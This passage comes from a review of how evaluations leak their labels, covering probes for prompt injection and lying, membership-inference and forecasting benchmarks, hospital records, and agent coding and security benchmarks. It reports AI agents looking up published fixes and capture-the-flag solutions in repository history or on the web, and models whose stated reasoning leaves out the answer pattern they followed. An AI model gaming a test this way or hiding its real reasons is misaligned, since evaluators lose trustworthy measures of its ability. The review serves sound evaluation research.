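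The probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts tend to be phrased. This is close to a content shortcut, because fixing it requires rewording the requests themselves. Paraphrasing also changes many things at once, so the experiment does not show which features of the phrasing mattered.

Kale and Vishwanath changed less at a time. They compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They then added examples of both to the training data, together with attacks stripped of their formatting. The table shows how often the probes raised an alarm, as medians over six open models:

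| What the agent has just read | Original probe | New classifier, original data | New classifier, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text without the injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| An attack without the special format | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Only the last row should raise an alarm. The middle column shows that most of the improvement came from the data, not the new classifier. But the repair was incomplete. The retrained probe still flagged 49% of the harmless notices when they appeared in two other attack formats. In new applications, it caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the original probe.

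Lie detectors have a similar weakness. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from models told to be a helpful assistant and false ones from models told to be, for example, "a staunch flat-earther". The system prompt, the instruction at the start of the conversation, therefore revealed the label perfectly. The team then placed both answers after the flat-earther's prompt, or whichever role had produced the false one. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

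| Data used to train the lie detector | Different system prompts | Same system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two detectors learned from data whose instructions differed by label, and both collapsed. But another detector trained on opposing instructions had its score fall only from 0.921 to 0.824, so this flaw does not always cause a collapse.

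Losing the system prompt as a cue would explain a fall to 0.5, but not below it. In the second test, the true answer also disobeys the prompt and is less likely to come from a model playing that role. A detector that had learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying would rate the true answer as more likely to be a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this separately with sums whose correct answer broke a formatting rule, and seven of the eight earlier types of detector scored below chance.

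Researchers have also used probes to look for "evaluation awareness", which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that these probes largely tracked the format of benchmark questions and failed when the format was moved to other text. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that training on pairs that separate format from context recovers a real signal.

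One simple precaution is to end every prompt with the same words. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to classify the request and read the hidden state after it. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "A" and "B". An irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference on Llama and added 1.3 points on Gemma, so a shared ending is not enough by itself. The model can still carry information about the earlier formatting to the end of the prompt.

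In all these cases the leak affects what the classifier learns. Although a better test reveals the fault, removing it requires retraining on data without the leak.

### Worked examples that share an answer

A prompt often includes a few solved questions as examples. If the answer to every example is A, the model may predict A for the next question too. This can happen by accident, since three four-option examples with randomly placed answers all have the same correct letter 1 time in 16, and five do 1 time in 256.

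Turpin and colleagues tested this deliberately in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by reordering the options in the examples so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as (A). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured position. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer but never mentioned the pattern, and when they chose a wrong option, they gave detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but that is the largest drop from several ways of biasing the prompt, and reordering may have had a smaller effect.

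*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) applied the same idea to computer-science questions from MMLU, giving all five examples the same answer letter, one letter at a time. Smaller models' scores changed significantly, and larger models showed some effect too.

The results for newer models are mixed. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave models examples in which the correct option was always first. The pattern moderately affected both ordinary models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither group mentioned the pattern often.

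*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from including three examples with the answer B in each prompt. The study tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical questions. When B was wrong for the new question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Their accuracy was unchanged or slightly lower when B was right, and slightly higher when it was wrong, the opposite of what a pull towards B would cause. The same models were susceptible to some cues, since they followed an explicit but wrong hint 74% to 85% of the time.

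Three examples may have been too few to establish a pattern. The questions were also easy for these models, which got 86% to 92% right without any cue and so rarely needed to guess. The sample is too small to exclude an effect of a few points.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for this leak. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a more visible cue, a black square beside the correct option in each example. In the new question, they put the square beside an option that might be wrong. When the square changed a model's answer to the marked option, three reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models leave position out of their reasoning because it seems an unreasonable basis for an answer.

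Biased examples in a test prompt do not change the model itself, so correcting the prompt and rerunning the test is enough. The original score can be too high or too low, depending on how often the test's answers match the examples.

### Giving a decoder the correct words

Some evaluations put the label directly into the model's input. A text decoder writes one word at a time, using the words before it. During training, developers usually give it the correct previous words instead of its own guesses, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. This method is called teacher forcing. Using it in a test reveals most of the answer to the decoder. If the correct sentence is "the film was not very good", the decoder receives "the film was not very" before it produces the last word, whatever it wrote earlier.

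*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that try to turn EEG recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles into the text they were reading. The published results for an earlier system came from tests that used teacher forcing. Jo and colleagues retrained one version of that system on EEG and another on random noise, then tested each version on both kinds of input. No sentence appeared in both the training and the test data.

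The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also appear in the correct sentence:

| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score. More seriously, a decoder that had received only noise did as well as one trained on EEG. With teacher forcing, the two decoders produced identical text for a review of a mediocre film, including the words "good" and "movie". Without teacher forcing, the EEG decoder produced text for the same review about someone's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

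Turning off teacher forcing would have shown that the model wrote poorly, but not that it made no use of the EEG, since a score of 13.7 could have passed for a weak but real result. The noise test was needed to show that the EEG contributed nothing measurable. With another language model, T5, EEG scored about a point higher than noise without teacher forcing. Jo and colleagues give no margin of error, so this difference could be a trace of real information or chance. This failure differs from the one in the block-design experiments, where the EEG revealed the label through its timing.

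Teacher forcing during testing inflates only the score. Anyone with the trained model can correct the score by repeating the test without teacher forcing, but this does not train the decoder to use the EEG.

According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues later recommended that researchers prioritize tests without teacher forcing and show that EEG significantly outperforms noise before claiming that a model has learned from it. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) says that several well-known systems have had to rely on teacher forcing because their output is too poor to assess without it. The DeWave paper acknowledges this openly and treats the task as identifying each word given the correct previous one. If the same system does worse with noise, that can be a fair test of whether EEG helps predict the next word. It can't show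 that a device could write for someone who can't speak, because nobody would have the correct previous words to give the device.

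## Dates that give away the answer in memorisation and forecasting tests

Two sets of texts can have the same format and still reveal their labels if one set is older than the other. This happens in tests of whether a model was trained on a text and in tests of whether it can predict an event. In the SETI competition, the revealing timestamps were attached to the files. In these tests, the clues to the date are mostly in the text, because the researchers chose their examples by date.

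### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data, so each text is labelled "member" or "non-member". It matters for copyright disputes, privacy and detecting contamination. The methods are called attacks, and most use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in a text, which tend to be higher if the text was in the training data. Researchers need texts with known labels to test an attack, but many developers do not disclose their training data.

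*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) uses dates to label pages as members or non-members of a model's training data. In its benchmark, WikiMIA, the members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are 394 event pages created after the start of 2023. A model released between those dates cannot have trained on the newer pages and probably trained on the older ones, because developers commonly use Wikipedia as training data. The paper's own attack, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of words to which the model gives the lowest probability. It had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models.

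This method gives reliable labels, but anything that reveals a page's date also reveals its label. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, without using a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and its most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

### Attacks that never look at the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, call such methods blind. They built blind methods for eight published benchmarks and compared them with the best results reported for real attacks. Some benchmarks use AUC. Others use the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of non-members:

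| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
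| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the blind methods are crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. For the arXiv papers in the fifth row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022.

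The blind method's lead is tiny in three of the rows. But even if a method without access to the model only does about as well as an attack, the attack's score on that benchmark is not evidence that it extracted any information from the model. The attacks may still have detected more than dates. The blind word-counting methods also had an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, whereas Min-K% Prob needs no such training.

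### Matching the dates is not enough

Several of these benchmarks came from researchers who knew about the problem and tried to remove it. The Gutenberg benchmark, for example, used only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the members were added to the Project Gutenberg website before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. The site had meanwhile changed the text it adds to the start of each book, and links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Das and colleagues' blind method used small differences like this one.

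Deleting the added text helps only partly. When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, their word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. The books added later used fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

Some of the researchers behind the Gutenberg benchmark later narrowed the gap to one month by comparing arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference with a March deadline. But the blind method identified only 2.7% of members, so narrowing the gap had removed most of the leak. The narrower gap also limits the benchmark to papers from two months.

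LAION-MI leaks membership through translation rather than dates. Its non-members come from a multilingual collection, with captions machine-translated into English. Stray Cyrillic letters and non-breaking spaces appear almost only in the members, because the translation software rarely or never produced them.

### Random splits

The safest way to get comparable members and non-members is to divide one collection at random before training. The Pile, a large public collection of text, has an official random split, and the open Pythia models were trained on its training part. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on these models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub, a site for sharing code.

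On the random split of Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579. With only the non-members changed, to articles created from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model had an AUC of 0.796. The model had not memorised any more than before, so the difference of 0.217 came from the choice of non-members.

Even with a random split, non-members can overlap with the training data, because texts on the internet repeat each other. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data. Removing the articles with the most overlap leaves non-members that are unusually unlike the training data. After Duan and colleagues did this, the AUC of one simple attack on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

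Meeus and colleagues showed that this kind of filtering creates a new leak. Their blind classifier scored 0.51 on the randomly split GitHub files and 0.86 after strict filtering. The attempt to clean the data helped reveal the label, as deleting the pneumonia codes did.

Scores near 0.5 could mean that models retain little trace of individual texts, or that the attacks are weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations with an attack that needs much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 small language models on random subsets of the same web text to measure how a model's loss on a text changes when that text is in the training data. This attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw each text once, as is common in large training runs.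 For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model saw half as many texts twice each. Models do retain a trace of individual texts, but it is far weaker than the scores on date-based benchmarks suggested.

### Membership benchmarks in 2026

Newer benchmarks create the random split in different ways. One of them, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a copy of a model saved partway through training. Texts already used in training are members, and those still to come are non-members. This split is random if the developer shuffled the data before training, as developers usually do. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split of the Pile. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The method works only if the developer has released the training data, its order and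 the intermediate copies of the model, and most developers do not release all of these.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups instead of randomising them. They used OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is fully public, and chose members that resembled the non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The blind classifier's AUC averaged 0.50, and the best attack's averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. Matching leaves more room for doubt than randomising because it covers only the properties that someone thought to match. Some sources also have fewer than 160 texts of each kind, so a blind classifier has few examples to learn a subtle difference from.

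Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, used a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to add to the training data, and repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with those documents inserted. They could compare the result with the original OLMo 2 model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents.

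For documents the model had seen once, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 and caught only 3.8% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Investigators of a commercial model would not have such a close comparison model, and attacks without one stayed within 0.07 of chance. Testing a whole collection gave much stronger evidence. With a close comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

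Banaei and colleagues also found that arXiv papers they had not inserted became more predictable, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. An investigator who saw only that a paper had become more predictable could easily have concluded that the model had trained on it.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

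Researchers can test whether a model can predict events by asking it about the future and waiting, but this may take months or years. Many therefore use a backtest, in which the model must forecast a past event using only information from before it happened. The label is the outcome, and any later information may reveal it.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

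The choice of questions can leak the answer before the model reads any evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a 2025 backtest includes the question because its answer is already known, the answer must be no. If a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 already has an answer, it must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered by this kind of reasoning, without forecasting. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

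Questions written from news reports after the event can also reveal their answers, because news covers what happened more than what did not. For example, one dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Its creators had added altered questions with the opposite answer to balance it, but this did not remove the cues.

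### Search results from the future

Forecasting models usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the question's date. Most researchers rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this method with about 390 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They retrieved roughly 100 pages per question on Google and 90 on DuckDuckGo, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then judged whether each page contained later information:

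| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave strong evidence from after the cut-off date | 71% | 81% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The later information got in by four routes:

- Someone had updated an old page. A database of missile tests from 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- Something beside the main text was new. A 2016 article about North Korea had a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023.
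- The page's stated date was wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- An event was missing from a list. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there had not been one.

Older questions were affected more, because pages had more time to change. About 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge's ratings matched those of human reviewers on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

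El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaks affected forecasts on 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer. A model scored 0.244 without searching, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages (lower is better), so the leaks accounted for nearly all the apparent benefit of searching. The inflation would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because some questions have no leaking page and the model would also see many clean pages.

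Even when old pages haven't changed, a search engine can leak later information through its ranking, because it ranks them using present-day information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They acknowledge that this kind of leak is hard to prove, since nobody knows what the same search would have returned in 2018.

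### Filtering the results or saving them in advance

One remedy is to check each result's content and discard anything that mentions later events. *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, does this, and its audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, although many of these facts would not settle the question.

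Discarding updated pages also causes a bias. A page may have contained misleading evidence before its update, and Paleka and colleagues point out that removing the page makes the question easier than it really was.

A more reliable remedy is to save the search results while the outcome is still unknown. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, did this for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Starting in September 2026, they ran searches on four services every two days for two weeks and stored what came back. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions. One of the services had no suitable date filter. These are the results for the other three, with the Brier scores of one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash:

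| Search | Questions with the outcome all but stated, no filter | The same, with date filter | Brier score, with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, repeated afterwards | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated afterwards | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated afterwards | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, saved in advance | 10% | – | 0.224 |

Exa's filter made no real difference because it let through undated results, which made up 61% of Exa's results. The 10% in the last row comes mostly from false alarms and from facts that were already public when the search took place.

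The leak could have reversed the study's main conclusion. On the saved evidence, all four models did worse than the market, with final Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 against the market's 0.176. Someone who had used Exa's date filter might have concluded that Gemini was far better than the market. However, nobody can try a new search query on saved results, so a team that wants to test a better way of searching has to collect new evidence on open questions.

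### Models that remember the outcome

A perfect archive does not help if the model learned the outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to judge whether inflation will rise, based on a 2021 statement by the US central bank. A model trained on commentary from 2022 can recall that inflation rose. This is contamination rather than a procedural side channel, but it inflates the same score.

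Developers publish a knowledge cut-off date for most models, and researchers often use only questions from after that date. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may still have learned from later data. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When told that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, although earlier reports of a planned meeting could also explain the answer. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody later adds newer facts to its instructions. Tests of coding agents have a similar problem when the agent can see later code changes.

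### When a doctor orders a test

In a backtest, the leaked information comes from after the prediction date. Hospital records are a harder case because they contain signals that are available in time but come from how the hospital works. Agniel and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2018 that the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test could predict a patient's survival better than the test's result.

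A likely reason is that doctors order tests when they are worried. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with a life-threatening illness (class 4 on a standard scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). The existence of a result is therefore evidence about a patient's health, even without knowing its value.

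In this invented example, a hospital takes blood from 1,000 patients. It tests 100 of them at night because a doctor is concerned, and 20 of those die. Of the 900 tested during the day, 18 die. A rule that ranks every night-time patient as more likely to die than every daytime patient has an AUC of 0.72 without using any blood result.

The time of a test order is not a leak under Rosset and colleagues' rule for predictions about the future, because the hospital already knows it. If the aim is to decide which patients need an intensive care bed, the doctor's concern is useful evidence, and ignoring it could lead to deaths. That concern reflects what the doctor saw at the bedside, so it is more than an accident of record-keeping.

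There are also good reasons not to count the signal. A score that comes from the time of day does not support a paper's claim that a model has found signs of disease in blood chemistry. A doctor who ordered an urgent test and then relied on the model would also be counting the same evidence twice, as with the hip X-rays.

The signal can also disappear when testing practices change. If the hospital in the example began testing every patient at a randomly chosen hour, the rule's AUC would fall to 0.5, even if the patients and their illnesses stayed the same. A model trained at one hospital could fail in the same way at another with different testing habits. Doctors who trusted the model might also order fewer urgent tests, which would remove the evidence it relied on.

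Both answers can be right about the same model because they concern different uses. A hospital can legitimately use the order time if it wants the best prediction under its present routines and checks that those routines have not changed, but the order time is a leak in a study of what can be learned from the blood results themselves. In both cases, readers need to know how much of the score comes from the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information and is partly available to its model, so it includes control analyses to measure how much the pattern contributes.

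## Agent benchmarks with answers left in the test environment

A forecasting backtest leaks when a model's search results include pages from after the event. In an agent benchmark, the later information may already be on the computer the model uses. An agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and sometimes browse the web. The benchmark gives it a task and an environment, usually an isolated copy of a computer with the files and programs it needs. An automatic scorer then checks the result, for instance by running tests on the code the agent wrote.

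In an agent benchmark, the label is the solution to the task, such as a repaired program or a secret string. The people who prepare the environment normally have the solution because the scorer depends on it, and they can easily leave a copy where the agent can find it. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents had found the solution to one of its security tasks in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it.

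### Bug fixes in the repository history

SWE-bench is a widely used test of whether agents can repair software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a real issue, typically a bug report, that developers have resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The scorer then runs tests that the agent does not see. Some fail on the old code and should pass on repaired code, and others check that nothing else has broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed for fairness.

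A software project's repository stores its current files and a record of every change. Restoring the files to an earlier date does not delete the record of later changes. If that record stays in the environment, the folder that contains the bug also contains the developers' fix.

SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove the later history. Members of the team said on the technology site Hacker News that they had wrongly believed their code was enough to hide it. They had read many transcripts of agents at work without noticing the problem, and thought this was because only recent models had begun to exploit it. They released new environments without the relevant changes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that they did more cleaning in early 2026.

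One member of the team said the fault had affected "a tiny fraction" of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. But another participant quoted the team's earlier comment that it had made only a quick preliminary search and could not check existing runs automatically, so the claim is an impression rather than a count. CAISI found some support for the claim in its own logs, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes but CAISI found no case of it looking at the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI acknowledges that its search may have missed cases.

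In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of how often submitted repairs contained the developers' fix word for word, ignoring comments. The average on Verified was 6.7%, and the highest was 13%, apart from one submission that had apparently included the official fixes by mistake. These figures cannot establish how many agents had used the history, because a repair may also match if it is short and has only one natural form, or if the model remembers the fix from training. The check also misses agents that read the fix and rewrite it.

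### A leak that the model has to look for

The cues in the mammography archives worked because one rule, such as a cut-off on image width, held across many records. No such rule holds across repository histories, because each repository contains a different fix and the size or format of its history does not reveal that fix. A control classifier trained on such features would probably stay at chance. A model that read only the bug report and the current code would also gain nothing from the history.

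The leak affects scores only when an agent finds the record, recognises the right change and copies it. It can therefore be harmless for years and then inflate the scores of the first models that search the environment. An answer left in one environment can reveal the solution to that task even if there is no pattern across the dataset.

An ordinary step in an agent's work may lead it to start looking for an existing answer. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but the machine had been set up after the bug was fixed, so the program worked correctly. The agent inferred that a fix already existed and began to look for it.

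### How much the fixes raised scores

Jain writes for Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own model, Composer. Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository history, because Cursor's copies of the environments predated SWE-bench's correction.

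Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The auditor had found that the model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, so a drop of only 14 percentage points suggests that it could have passed most of those tasks without looking up the answer. It might have worked out the repair or remembered it from training, but this comparison is not enough to tell which.

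The same change affected models very differently on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Restricted environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
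| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment but by only 6.0 points in the restricted one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappears. Composer drops from second place among these five to last. Cursor has a reason to stress the problem because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it also published a result that makes its own model look worse.

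Part of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, since programmers consult documentation and earlier changes. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that such help made little difference on these tasks, although a newer model might make better use of it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a narrower restriction that removes only the history after the bug report. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

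### Fixes remembered from training

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and contamination, not because of the repository history. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted, and roughly identified the later version of the software that had introduced it.

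A model can copy a fix from an open repository even if it never saw the fix in training. Deleting the history from the environment does not help if the model already remembers the fix from training. CAISI also distinguishes these two problems and points out that leaks during a test can affect even tasks written after the model's release.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found contamination rarer and less severe there. But the test environment can still leak answers, and Cursor's restrictions lowered the scores of Opus 4.8 and Composer more on Pro than on Multilingual. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Readers cannot tell how much of that rise reflects better programming without knowing what each agent could access during its test.

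### Twenty-two models on 23 security tasks

Cybench tests agents on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a file to get a secret string called the flag. The tasks come from past competitions, and many contestants have published their solutions online.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the AI security company dreadnode gave 23 of these tasks to 22 models from seven providers (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Each model tried each task once under each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave no rules about cheating. The standard set told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. The severe set listed forbidden sources and warned that using them would mean automatic failure. All the models had web search tools.

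A language model read every transcript for signs of cheating, and a program searched for signs the model had missed. The language model then rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the disagreements that remained. The table combines the paper's percentages with pass rates calculated from the paper's counts. It omits one model's runs with the standard instructions, which the researchers excluded because that model took almost no actions.

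| Instructions | Runs with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Passed without cheating | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Without instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. "Cheated" is a judgement about the purpose of the test, since no rule forbade looking up the answer. CAISI's *Background* defends the term by arguing that a score loses its meaning when a model defeats the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. Of the 167 runs with a cheating attempt, 161 included a web search for the solution and only 15 included a search of the agent's own environment.

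Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating and say it inflated some scores up to fivefold. The table does not support such a large effect on average. A pass counts as "cheated" if the run contained a cheating attempt, even if the attempt did not supply the answer. The overall pass rate also did not fall when the standard instructions discouraged cheating.

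The ordinary pass rate can overstate a model's ability, but the clean pass rate can understate it, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to find it unaided. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Without instructions against cheating, it passed 19 tasks, only eight of them without cheating, which the paper counts as 2.4-fold inflation. With the standard instructions, it passed 20, all without cheating. GPT-5.4, the source of the fivefold figure, went from two clean passes to nine. The fall in the pass rate from 41.5% to 36.6% with the severe instructions may be a better estimate of the average inflation, though the harsh wording may also have discouraged some legitimate work.

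### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, CAISI found it in about 0.3% of logs, and Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464). Only the second figure is directly comparable with 37.1% of passes, because the first is a share of logs.

The studies also defined cheating differently. The earlier audits counted runs in which an agent succeeded by using a published solution or another shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the competition or the challenge, even if it found nothing useful. They also counted failed attempts, but these cannot explain the 37.1%, which covers only passes.

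Newer models and better tools probably also contributed. CAISI found three successful look-ups by GPT-5, one by the older o3, and none by the other models it examined. Its agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, whereas dreadnode's agents had a dedicated search tool.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating may have lowered the rates in other evaluations. Such rules are unlikely to explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says its earlier Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up flags or solutions. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to score the same runs under both definitions.

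### What instructions changed

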